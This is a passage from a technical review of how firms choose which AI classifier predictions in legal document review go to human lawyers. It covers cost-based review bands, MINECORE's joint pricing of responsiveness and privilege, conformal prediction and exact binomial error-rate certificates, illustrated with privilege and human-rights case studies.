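DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that for calibrated scores only this threshold minimises expected cost, and that any systematic bias in the scores raises costs. For example, if confidence is three percentage points too high, a firm with an upper limit of 0.95 automates some predictions that are only 92% likely to be right. At $100 per error, leaving such a prediction unreviewed costs $8 on average, $3 more than reviewing it.

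DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether language models follow the rule when they decide for themselves whether to act or ask a human. The tasks included hotel bookings, loan applications and toxic comments, but no legal work. They told each model how accurate predictions of that kind usually were, then estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models would send half its decisions to a human. The estimates ranged from 53% to over 100%, and neither the size nor the family of a model predicted its threshold. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should ask a human when the expected accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default, and 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the model had more time to reason. It is safer to have ordinary software compare a calibrated score with the threshold than to let the model decide.

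*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the price of a review can vary from text to text. If an error costs $100, the review band is 0.01 to 0.99 for an email that costs $1 to read and 0.30 to 0.70 for a long agreement that costs $30. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the price of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly rate. Seven and a half minutes of review costs $5 at the $40 an hour that Yang and colleagues cite for contract attorneys. It costs $125 for an associate at $1,000 an hour, which is more than the $100 error. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers took longer over sensitive documents, so an average price may be too low for privilege review.

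### Different prices for different errors

Let $s$ be the probability that a document is privileged. Releasing a privileged document costs $1,000, withholding one that isn't privileged costs $50, and a review costs $5. Releasing the document unread costs $1,000s$ dollars on average, and withholding it unread costs $50(1-s)$ dollars. Review is the cheapest choice when both amounts exceed $5, so the review band covers values of $s$ between 0.005 and 0.90.

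| Probability of privilege | Cost of releasing unread | Cost of withholding unread | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $2 | $49.90 | Release |
| 0.03 | $30 | $48.50 | Review |
| 0.05 | $50 | $47.50 | Review |
| 0.50 | $500 | $25 | Review |
| 0.88 | $880 | $6 | Review |
| 0.95 | $950 | $2.50 | Withhold |

Review saves the most on documents with about a 0.048 probability of being privileged, far below 0.5, because releasing and withholding them both have an expected cost of $47.62. A lawyer with time for only one document should therefore review one at 0.05 before one at 0.50. The 0.048 figure is 50 / (50 + 1,000), which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives as the threshold for a system with no reviewers. Such a system should withhold every document above that threshold, including one that is 90% likely not to be privileged.

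The lower limit of 0.005 is hard to apply. If a firm finds five privileged documents among 1,000 held-out documents with scores near 0.005, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the firm can't tell whether documents with those scores belong in the band. In a collection where most documents have very low scores, that uncertainty could affect whether lawyers read thousands of them.

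### Reviewers who make mistakes

Oard and colleagues extend their privilege model to fallible reviewers by adding the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes to the price of a review. If all errors cost the same and the reviewer is wrong a share $e$ of the time, the rule becomes:

$$\min(s,\,1-s) > \frac{r}{K} + e$$

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time narrows the band from 0.05–0.95 to 0.10–0.90. Outside the narrower band, the classifier is either more reliable than the reviewer or close enough that a review would cost more than it saves.

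The effect is much larger when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of privileged documents and wrongly marks 5% of the others as privileged. At the prices in the table above, the band shrinks from 0.005–0.90 to about 0.008–0.29. For example, withholding a document with a 50% chance of being privileged, without review, costs $25 on average. Sending it to the reviewer costs $56.25 on average: $5 for the review, $50 for the chance that the reviewer releases a privileged document, and $1.25 for the chance that the reviewer wrongly withholds one that isn't. The firm should either withhold the document or find a more careful reviewer.

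This calculation assumes the reviewer's error rate is the same for every document. If reviewers make more mistakes on documents that are also hard for the classifier, the band should be even narrower.

### Reviewing a fixed share

Many firms start from the reviewer time they have available and review the least certain 10% or 30% of predictions. This method doesn't require them to estimate the cost of an error.

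The newsgroup experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how such a quota can affect accuracy. For each quota, the table gives the accuracy on the posts that humans did not review and the overall accuracy if reviewers make no mistakes, both when posts are chosen for review by uncertainty and when they are chosen at random.

| Share reviewed | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy, random selection | Errors per 100 reviews in the latest 10% |
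|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 78.1% | – |
| 10% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 80.3% | 70 |
| 20% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 82.5% | 51 |
| 30% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 84.7% | 40 |
| 40% | 94.4% | 96.6% | 86.9% | 24 |

If reviewers read the 30% of posts with the most uncertain predictions and made no mistakes, overall accuracy would be about 94%, compared with 85% if they read a random 30%. Choosing posts by uncertainty therefore adds about 10 percentage points to the 7 gained from random review. The benefit varies by task and is smaller on Amazon reviews with five possible star ratings, where the same calculation gives 88% for selected reviews and 81% for random ones.

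The last column relates a quota to the cost rule. Reviewers find 24 errors per 100 posts in the fourth tenth, so extending the quota from 30% to 40% is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about four reviews. A firm that chooses a quota is therefore implicitly assuming a cost per error.

Better scores can save a lot of reviewing. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured how many of 136 patients' records clinicians had to check before the error rate in a language model's labels fell to 5%. They had to check about 82% of the records in random order, 62% in order of the model's confidence, and 46% with a purpose-built selector. Across smaller samples from the same patients, they would have had to check about 30% with a perfect selector.

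Ranking predictions by the chance of error alone ignores the cost of each error and the time each review takes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do and whether a reviewer could correct it. In its test with a 20% review budget, ranking this way and ranking by risk alone let through almost the same number of wrong answers. The paper's ranking did better on a measure that accounts for which errors reviewers can fix, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about fixable errors. Legal teams can apply the idea by dividing each document's expected saving from review by the minutes it takes to read. A one-minute email with an expected saving of $10 should come before a 30-minute agreement with an expected saving of $60.

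A cost-based band can also flag more documents than the lawyers can read. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models flagged cases as a queue, which grows without limit if they arrive faster than reviewers can process them. For example, if the rule flags 400 of the 2,000 documents that arrive each day, seven lawyers who each read 56 a day fall eight documents further behind every day. The paper proposes lowering the flagged share to fit the reviewers' capacity, which means accepting more errors.

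*Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of delaying other work to the cost of a review. If an error costs $100 and a backlog adds $3 to a $5 review, the review band narrows from 0.05–0.95 to 0.08–0.92. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also lets the cost of asking an expert vary with the backlog. A firm with a court deadline may therefore need a narrower band in a busy week.

### Pricing responsiveness and privilege together

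In litigation, each document has two labels, and the cost of an error in one depends on the other. A wrong privilege label does no harm if the document is nonresponsive and stays with its owner. Oard and colleagues built a system for this problem in their 2018 study and called it MINECORE, for "minimizing the expected costs of review". Each document ends up in one of three places. The party produces it to the other side, enters it on the privilege log, or withholds it as nonresponsive. The three experts priced all six possible mistakes:

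| Mistake | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a document that belongs on the log | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Producing a nonresponsive document | $5 | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Logging a document that the party should produce | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Logging a nonresponsive document | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| Withholding a document that the party should produce | $15 | $8 | $1 |
| Withholding a document that belongs on the log | $15 | $8 | $1 |

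MINECORE works as follows:

1. Two classifiers estimate the probabilities that a document is responsive and that it is privileged. The system treats the two as independent and multiplies them to get the probability that each of the three outcomes is correct.
2. It provisionally assigns the document to the outcome with the lowest expected cost.
3. It calculates how much the expected cost would fall, on average, if a junior reviewer settled whether the document is responsive. Reviewers start with the largest saving and stop when the next one no longer exceeds the $1 price of a review.
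4. It updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation for privilege, with senior reviewers at $5 per document.

Suppose a document is 90% likely to be responsive and 30% likely to be privileged. The probability is 0.63 that it should be produced, 0.27 that it should be logged, and 0.10 that it should be withheld. At the first expert's prices, producing it costs $162.50 on average, logging it costs $94.80, and withholding it costs $13.50, so the system provisionally withholds it even though it is probably responsive.

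A responsiveness review would not change that. Even if the reviewer found the document responsive, withholding it would cost $15, far less than producing or logging it without knowing whether it is privileged. A privilege review, however, costs $5 and lowers the expected cost by $13.06, from $13.50 to about $0.44. A senior lawyer therefore checks the document for privilege, and the party then logs or produces it without checking whether it is responsive. A system that priced the two labels separately would miss this option.

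#### The experiments

Oard and colleagues found no public collection with both kinds of label, so they used Reuters news stories. One news topic stood for "responsive" and another for "privileged". They tested 120 pairs of topics, training on 23,149 stories and classifying 199,328 others. Between 3% and 7% of the stories were "responsive", and 1% to 20% of those were "privileged". The simulated reviewers made no mistakes. The table shows median total costs, including review and errors.

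| Method | Expert 1's prices | Expert 2's prices | Expert 3's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| No human review | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Review of scores nearest 0.5 | $106,000 | $26,000 | $10,000 |
| Human review throughout | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |

At the first expert's prices, reviewing the scores nearest 0.5 cost about 47% more than MINECORE, and more than having no human review. The comparison favours MINECORE because the other method reviewed the number of documents that was best for MINECORE, and labelled the rest with a cutoff of 0.5 instead of choosing the cheapest outcome. The 47% therefore reflects the benefit of using prices both to choose documents for review and to label the rest. MINECORE sent at most 9.5% of the documents to reviewers for responsiveness and at most 4% for privilege.

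At the third expert's prices, MINECORE reviewed nothing, even though that expert set the highest price for disclosing a privileged document. Oard and colleagues explain that the error costs were too low to justify review. Wrongly withholding a document cost only $1, so the system could always limit its expected loss to $1 by withholding, and a $1 review could never save more than it cost. The median total cost was $10,000, about the cost of withholding every responsive document, since there were between 6,000 and 14,000 of them. No court would accept withholding them all as discovery. The expert may well have been right that wrongly withholding one document does little harm, but withholding 10,000 would do far more than 10,000 times as much.

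#### The 2023 follow-up

Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2023), in *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review*, examined how to choose the documents that lawyers label to train the two classifiers. They used the same topic pairs and prices on 100,000 of the stories. The original study had trained on what amounted to a random sample. The alternatives were the documents most likely to be positive, the most uncertain ones, or an equal mix of the two.

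| Training documents | Expert 1's prices | Expert 2's prices | Expert 3's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $38,589 | $13,047 | $5,318 |
| Most likely positive | $39,373 | $10,398 | $2,742 |
| Most uncertain | $32,511 | $6,721 | $3,749 |
| Half of each | $19,890 | $5,766 | $2,129 |

These are average costs for the documents left after training. Labelling half of each kind cut the cost by roughly half or more at all three experts' prices, partly because the lawyers had already found many of the positive documents during training. With the largest training sets chosen this way, they had found 91% of them on average.

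Choosing training documents like this gives the training set a much higher base rate than the rest of the collection. Molinari and colleagues therefore tried a correction that estimates the base rate in the rest of the collection from the classifier's scores and adjusts the probabilities to match. The correction raised the cost with the half-and-half training set from $19,890 to $33,504 at the first expert's prices, and from $2,129 to $8,748 at the third's.

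The correction assumes label shift, which did not hold here because the lawyers had labelled documents picked by the classifier. Molinari and colleagues tested this explanation using training sets with the same raised base rates but with documents chosen at random within each label. On those sets, the correction cut costs at the first expert's prices by 52% to 77%. A firm that trains its classifier on documents that were not chosen at random should therefore test any base-rate correction on a random sample before using it to set a review band.

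### A simulated privilege review

*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) tested several review thresholds for privilege classification. The 5,000 documents were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of error rates in a real case. Two attorneys labelled the documents. An agent that used the language model GPT-4o to search and classify in several steps gave ten separate answers for each document. The system sent a document to a lawyer if the entropy of the ten answers exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold means more review.

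The table shows how many documents went to lawyers and what share of the privileged documents the process would have released. The last column is an added calculation of how much it costs to prevent one more release by moving down from the row above. It assumes that 10% of documents are privileged and each review costs $5.

| Threshold | Sent to lawyers | Privileged documents released | Cost per additional release prevented |
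|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 8.3% | – |
| 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% | $194 |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% | $297 |
| 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% | $807 |
| Full review | 100% | 0.4% | $2,004 |

Under these assumptions, a firm that puts the cost of a disclosure at $600 should choose a threshold of 0.5, and one that puts it at $1,000 should choose 0.3. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the 0.5 threshold reduces releases by 61% while lawyers read fewer than a quarter of the documents. They also estimate that it saves 76% of attorney hours at "comparable" risk to full manual review, but the two risks, 3.2% and 0.4%, differ by a factor of eight.

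The thresholds are hard to transfer to another system. They apply to disagreement among answers, so 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of privilege. With ten answers, a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.47 bits and an eight-to-two split has 0.72, and no split falls in between. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 bits should therefore flag the same documents, yet the reported shares flagged are 23.7% and 12.4%. The study must have used another scale, which it does not specify. The tests also did not separate the threshold's effect from that of the system's other safeguards.

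### Who can put a price on an error

Review costs appear on invoices, but people have to guess what errors cost, and even experienced people's guesses differ greatly. The first expert put the cost of wrongly logging a document at 150 times the third expert's figure. Molinari and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had different uses in mind, and Oard and colleagues had let each of them choose the case. Oard and colleagues also warn that people struggle to express uncertain losses in the same units as certain ones, and often make contradictory choices.

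The person who pays for review often isn't the one harmed by an error. In a privilege review, the client would pay for a bad settlement, so the client should at least approve the cost assigned to disclosing a privileged document. If a legal-aid group misses a violation, the applicant bears the loss. A cost based only on the group's own losses would be close to zero, so almost no complaint would reach a lawyer. In litigation, the opposing party also has an interest, because assigning a low cost to wrongful withholding keeps evidence from them. Oard and colleagues expect that opposing lawyers would have to agree on both the costs and the method of estimating probabilities.

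A fixed price per error also fits the law poorly. Courts expect a reasonable review, so they may forgive a few mistakes but punish a large number severely. The third expert's prices show what can happen when a system multiplies a small price by thousands of documents. A firm can guard against this by capping the number of responsive documents that it may withhold unread, even if the prices would justify withholding more.

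Oard and colleagues show how to calculate the cost of an error from the amount at stake in a case. In their example, each privileged document a party releases adds 0.05% to the chance of a bad settlement, and withholding 20% more documents than it should would force the party into one. With $125,000 at stake and 10,000 privileged documents, each kind of error costs $62.50, and under their model every document should be reviewed. With $3,000 at stake and 5,000 privileged documents, none should be. The first result depends on their assumption that no error probability is below 5%. If a classifier could reliably identify documents with a 1% chance of either error, reviewing them at $5 each would not be worthwhile.

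#### When no figure is defensible

A firm can work backwards from a proposed band to the cost it implies for a wrong release. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this when errors have unequal costs. In the simple case with perfect reviewers, the implied cost is the review cost divided by the band's lower limit. If each review costs $5, a lower limit of 0.2 implies that a disclosure costs $25, which few litigators would accept. With a limit of 0.005, lawyers read 200 documents at the edge of the band to find one that is privileged. Lawyers can more easily say whether they would read 200 documents to prevent one disclosure than what a disclosure costs.

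The same reasoning works for a whole collection. Oard and colleagues compare a $250,000 manual review of 50,000 documents with a free classifier, and calculate that the manual review prevents 9,500 disclosures. The review would pay for itself if a disclosure costs more than about $26. But their figures treat all 50,000 documents as privileged. If only 10% were, the review would prevent 950 disclosures, and the break-even cost per disclosure would be about $263. A firm that doesn't know whether a disclosure costs $1,000 or $10,000 can still conclude that the review is worth paying for, because both amounts are above $263.

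Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different prices to show how much the disagreement matters. The three experts priced disclosure at $100, $600 and $1,000, which puts the lower limit for a $5 privilege review at a 5%, 0.8% and 0.5% chance of privilege, respectively. All three would review a document with a 10% chance if the only alternative were to release it, and none would review one with a 0.2% chance. They disagree only about documents between 0.5% and 5%, so the firm can count those and calculate the cost of reviewing them all.

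When the range is still wide, Oard and colleagues suggest reviewing somewhat further down the list than the model's recommended cutoff. They call this an "administrator's discount", after the NASA administrator who told President Kennedy that Apollo would cost $20 billion when his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion.

American courts weigh the burden of further review against its likely value under the doctrine of proportionality. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) proposes using the rate at which continued review finds responsive documents to inform that judgement. For example, a party can show the court that its last 1,000 reviews found only three responsive documents, without estimating the cost of a missed document. This approach requires a tool that ranks documents finely. In the paper's case study, Relativity's aiR offered only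 a strict and a liberal cutoff, with "no principled way to choose between them".

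## Choosing the review band to certify an error rate

A firm that can't estimate the cost of an error can limit the error rate instead. For example, it may decide that at most 5% of automated predictions can be wrong, then use a random sample of held-out labelled cases to find the largest share of predictions it can automate within that limit. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the threshold is chosen on labelled cases.

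### Conformal sets for two labels

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels for each text and sizes the sets so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the true label. Its literature calls this share "coverage". Here it is called set coverage, to keep it apart from the share of predictions that are automated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. With two labels and a 90% target, it works as follows:

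1. For each of $n$ labelled emails, subtract the probability that the classifier gave the true label from 1. A high result means the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the results and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it $q$.
3. For a new email, put every label with a probability of at least $1-q$ into the set.
4. Automate the prediction if the set has one label, and send the email to a lawyer otherwise.

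Suppose 19 labelled emails give results of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.93. Since 0.9 × 20 is 18, $q$ is the 18th value, 0.70, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.30. A new email with a probability of 0.85 for "privileged" gets only that label, because "not privileged" has a probability of 0.15. An email with a probability of 0.60 for "privileged" gets both labels and goes to a lawyer. The review band therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.70.

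If the new email comes from the same source as the 19, its result is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined order. In 18 of those positions, the result is no higher than $q$ and the set contains the true label, which gives the 90%. This argument doesn't require the classifier to be accurate.

The 90% is also an average over all the samples of labelled emails the firm might have drawn. With only 19 emails in the sample, there is about an 8% chance that the true set coverage is below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 labelled cases, which usually give a set coverage between 88% and 92%.

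### Why set coverage differs from accuracy

A set with both labels always contains the true one, so it counts as a success even though the classifier has decided nothing. The misses therefore all fall on the one-label sets, which are the predictions that no lawyer checks, and on any empty sets. Empty sets appear when $q$ is below 0.5 and neither label is probable enough. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the resulting error rate. With $\alpha$ as the share of sets that miss the true label:

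$$\text{error rate among one-label sets}=\frac{\alpha-\text{share of empty sets}}{\text{share of one-label sets}}$$

If 10% of prediction sets miss the true label, none are empty and half contain one label, then 20% of the automated predictions are wrong. This calculation is exact when the system learns each true label before the next case arrives. It is an approximation when the system uses one fixed sample of labelled cases, as is usual in legal work.

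The numerator is the escaped-error rate, so a target of 90% set coverage limits escaped errors to about 10% of all cases. That limit is often too loose to be useful, since a classifier that is wrong on 8% of cases would meet it without any review.

A model can meet its set coverage target without making useful predictions. Adetunji (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, tried to predict premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus in 300 pregnancies. The model ranked cases no better than chance, yet 89.7% of its sets contained the true outcome, close to the 90% target, because 72.7% of the sets included both labels. Of the remaining one-label predictions, only 62.4% were right. The paper describes this as 4.9 times the rate of premature births, but predicting a full-term birth every time would have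 been right 87.3% of the time.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses sets to increase the number with exactly one label at the same set coverage. With two labels and no empty sets, the number of errors that escape review stays the same while the number of automated predictions rises, so the error rate among automated predictions falls.

### An exact bound on the error rate

A firm that wants to limit selective risk, the share of automated predictions that are wrong, can do so directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method for neural networks that uses the exact binomial distribution. For a given threshold, the firm counts the labelled cases that the rule would have automated, $n$, and the errors among them, $x$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $b$ that solves:

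$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=0.05$$

If the true error rate were $b$, a sample would have $x$ or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The firm may use the threshold if $b$ is no higher than its limit.

With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=0.05$, so the bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. For 25 cases without an error, the bound is 11.3%, so the true error rate could still be more than one in ten. The table shows how many automated cases a firm needs to certify a limit of 5% or 1%.

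| Errors found | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

These figures count only cases that the rule would automate. If it automates 40% of cases, the firm needs to label about 150 cases to get 59 that the rule would automate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was right 93.5% of the time. Using about 5,000 labelled images, they certified an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence while automating about 79% of new images. The error rate on the automated images was 0.92%. The method can therefore automate most cases when the classifier is good and there are many labelled examples.

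### Trying several thresholds

The bound holds for a threshold chosen in advance, but a firm usually wants to try several and keep the one that automates the most. Suppose the firm has 500 labelled emails, four candidate thresholds and a 5% limit on the error rate.

| Confidence threshold | Emails automated | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Bound corrected for four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
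| 0.99 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 380 | 17 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 7.5% |

A firm that looks only at the observed error rate would choose a threshold of 0.80 and automate 76% of its emails. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this shortcut in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using simulations with 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit. The true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were, because the shortcut tends to select thresholds at which the sample happened to contain few errors.

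Using the upper bound helps, but each threshold the firm tries is another chance for a lucky sample to make a bad threshold look acceptable. If each of four tests has a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 20%. The last column applies the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. The firm can still certify 0.95 and automate 40% of its emails. For a 5% error limit, the number of error-free cases needed to certify a threshold rises from 59 when the firm tries one threshold to 104 when it tries ten and 149 when it tries a hundred.

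Two methods shrink or avoid this correction. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the range, so with 5,000 cases they test only about 13 thresholds and divide the allowed failure probability by 13. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, recommend fixed-sequence testing, which starts with the threshold most likely to pass and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction, provided that the firm fixes the order before looking at the labels. In the table, 0.99 and 0.95 pass at the ordinary 95% bound and 0.90 fails, so the firm stops there. With twice as many labelled emails and the same error rate at 0.90 (18 errors in 600), the bound would fall to 4.4% and the firm could automate 60% of its emails.

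The stopping rule matters because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate among automated predictions. In the example of the 19 emails, a review band from 0.30 to 0.70 leaves 13 to be automated, and 12 of those are right. The one error has a confidence of 0.93. If the firm automates only predictions with a confidence above 0.90, six remain, including that error, and the error rate rises from 8% to 17%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal guarantees to error rates that can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter.

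The correction is easy to get wrong in practice. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove their guarantee with a Bonferroni correction, then say they use fixed-sequence testing instead. Their published algorithm uses neither, since it tests every threshold without a correction, continues after failures and keeps the last threshold that passes.

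One of their results also shows a limitation of the guarantee. With a 5% error limit and a language model that got 35% of its questions wrong, the method found no acceptable threshold in 86 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other 14, the error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%, above the limit. A correct procedure only makes it unlikely that the firm will draw a sample that approves a bad threshold. When almost no samples lead to approval, a large share of the approved thresholds can be bad ones that passed by luck. A vendor who reports a certificate should therefore also report how many earlier attempts failed.

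Some tools use Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid and simpler than the exact bound but much looser. Zhou and Wang calculate that for 200 thresholds, a 5% error limit and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,520 error-free cases, while the exact bound requires 149. Even the exact bound can allow little automation. In their simulation with 200 labelled examples and errors in 10% of cases, an average of 54.5% of cases could be automated at a 10% limit but only 0.8% at a 5% limit.

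### Rare labels

A classifier can meet a limit on the overall error rate even if it gets every example of a rare label wrong. If 2% of a firm's emails are privileged, a classifier that labels every email "not privileged" has a 2% error rate. It would meet a 5% limit, but the firm would hand every privileged email to its opponent.

Set coverage has the same weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show that if at most a share $\alpha$ of all sets miss the true label, the guaranteed coverage for a label with base rate $\pi$ is only $1-\alpha/\pi$. In the ECtHR test data, 10.2% of cases have no violation. A 90% guarantee across all cases therefore becomes a guarantee of only about 2% for cases without a violation, because all the misses could fall on them.

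The usual remedy is to compute a separate $q$ for each label, using only the labelled cases with that label. This takes at least 9 cases of the label for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target. With fewer cases of the rare label, the method adds that label to every set, so it can never automate a prediction of the common one. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with lung cancer patients, where separate thresholds reduced the number of high-risk patients cleared without review, but only by sending nearly all patients to review. They treat this as a sign that the sample has too few labelled cases of the rare label.

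A firm reviewing emails for privilege would want to limit the share of privileged emails it releases unread. To certify a limit of 5% for one threshold, it needs 59 labelled privileged emails, none of which the rule would have released. If 2% of emails are privileged, finding 59 in a random sample means reading about 2,950, which costs $14,750 at $5 each. Certifying the same limit for a Convention article violated in 1% of cases would take about 5,900 labelled cases, more than half of the ECtHR dataset. Li and colleagues also use separate labelled cases to correct the probabilities, set the thresholds and measure the result, which further increases the number needed.

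### A triage system for human rights cases

Saka applied both approaches to the 1,000 ECtHR test cases, using the word-frequency classifier. The baseline was conformal prediction. For the tuned system, Saka used a separate threshold for each predicted label and chose the pair that automated the most cases while keeping an exact 95% bound on the error rate within 5%. Saka randomly split the cases in half 200 times, using one half to set the thresholds and the other to test them.

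The table gives average results. The two rows for always answering "violation" are added calculations that assume the system automates an equally large random selection of cases.

| Rule | Cases automated | Automated predictions correct | Escaped errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned system | 14% | 96.8% | 0.5% |
| Always "violation" | 14% | 89.8% | 1.4% |
| Conformal baseline | 29% | 85.9% | 3.8% |
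| Always "violation" | 29% | 89.8% | 3.0% |

The 0.5% is a share of all cases, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of errors. The share of the classifier's errors that escaped human review was 3.7%.

The baseline shows how set coverage differs from accuracy. Errors that escaped review made up only 3.8% of all cases, within the 5% target, yet 14% of the baseline's automated predictions were wrong. It is also a weak comparison, since it did worse than answering "violation" every time. The classifier itself also did worse than that before review. If the 3.7% of its errors that escaped make up 0.5% of all cases, it was wrong on about 14% of cases, whereas always answering "violation" is wrong on 10.2%.

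The tuned system makes fewer errors than always answering "violation". In a test half of 500 cases, it automated about 70 and got about two wrong, whereas answering "violation" on a random 70 would get about seven wrong. Lawyers had to read the other 430. Lowering the required accuracy from 95% to 90% raised the automated share only from about 14% to about 20%.

The accuracy floor failed in 1.5% of splits for "violation" predictions and 46% for "no violation" predictions. A valid 95% bound should fail in at most 5%. Saka attributes the "no violation" failures to the small number of cases without a violation, and reports that 25 such cases with no errors still leave an upper bound of 7% on the error rate. At 95% confidence, that bound is 11.3%, as calculated above. A 7% bound would require 42 error-free cases, or lowering the confidence to about 84% with 25 cases.

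A small sample can't fully explain the failures, because no threshold would pass a valid bound if the sample were too small. Half of the test set contains about 51 cases without a violation (Saka says about 75), and a 5% limit requires at least 59 correct predictions. The system should therefore have sent all "no violation" predictions to human review in nearly every split. Saka chose the thresholds by searching a grid and mentions no correction for trying many of them, which may account for some of the failures. Others may be due to chance in the test halves, since a single error among 15 automated "no violation" predictions would put the measured rate at 6.7%.

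Saka recommends a larger set of labelled cases, which would help only if it contained more cases without a violation. The test set has roughly 102 such cases, and the balanced sample of 200 had already used 100 of them. Moving to the full 1,000 cases added about 800 cases with a violation and about two without, and the failure rate for "no violation" stayed at 46%.

Saka had already used the same 1,000 cases to decide which parts of the system to drop, so they were not a fresh test of the final version. Saka also works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, so someone without a commercial interest in the result should repeat the study. For now, the study supports automating about one case in seven when the prediction is "violation". A legal-aid group that wanted to turn complaints away without reading them would need to automate "no violation" predictions, and the study doesn't support that.

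### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume exchangeability: the labelled and new cases must resemble each other as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. Saka's random splits ensure this. In use, the labelled cases would be older than the new ones, and the court, its caseload and the law may have changed in between.

Zhou and Wang tested what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated six groups of cases that differed in difficulty and in how common errors were. When the labelled and new cases came from all six groups, the exact bound failed in at most 1% of trials. When they set the threshold on three groups and applied it to the other three, the bound failed in 11% to 30% of trials, above the permitted 10%. They then computed a threshold for each labelled group and used the strictest. At a 10% error limit, this cut failures from 27% to 1%, but the share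 of cases automated fell from 62% to 2%.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%. Similarly, a certified error rate could be 5% overall but much higher among complaints against one state or emails from one department. A firm can compute separate guarantees for groups it names in advance, but each group then needs its own labelled cases.

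No method can extend the guarantee to every individual case without further assumptions. A legal-aid group with a valid certificate can tell its funders, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of its automated predictions are wrong. The chance of error for a particular applicant can still be higher than 5%, for example if her complaint is of a kind that the classifier usually gets wrong.

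## Why confident predictions can be wrong

A review band catches only the errors whose scores fall inside it. Suppose a classifier gives 5,000 contracts a score of 0.98 for "compliant". If the scores were accurate, 100 of those predictions would be wrong, but 200 are. With a review band from 0.30 to 0.70, lawyers see none of these errors. Widening the band to 0.10–0.90 gives lawyers more to read but still catches none of them.

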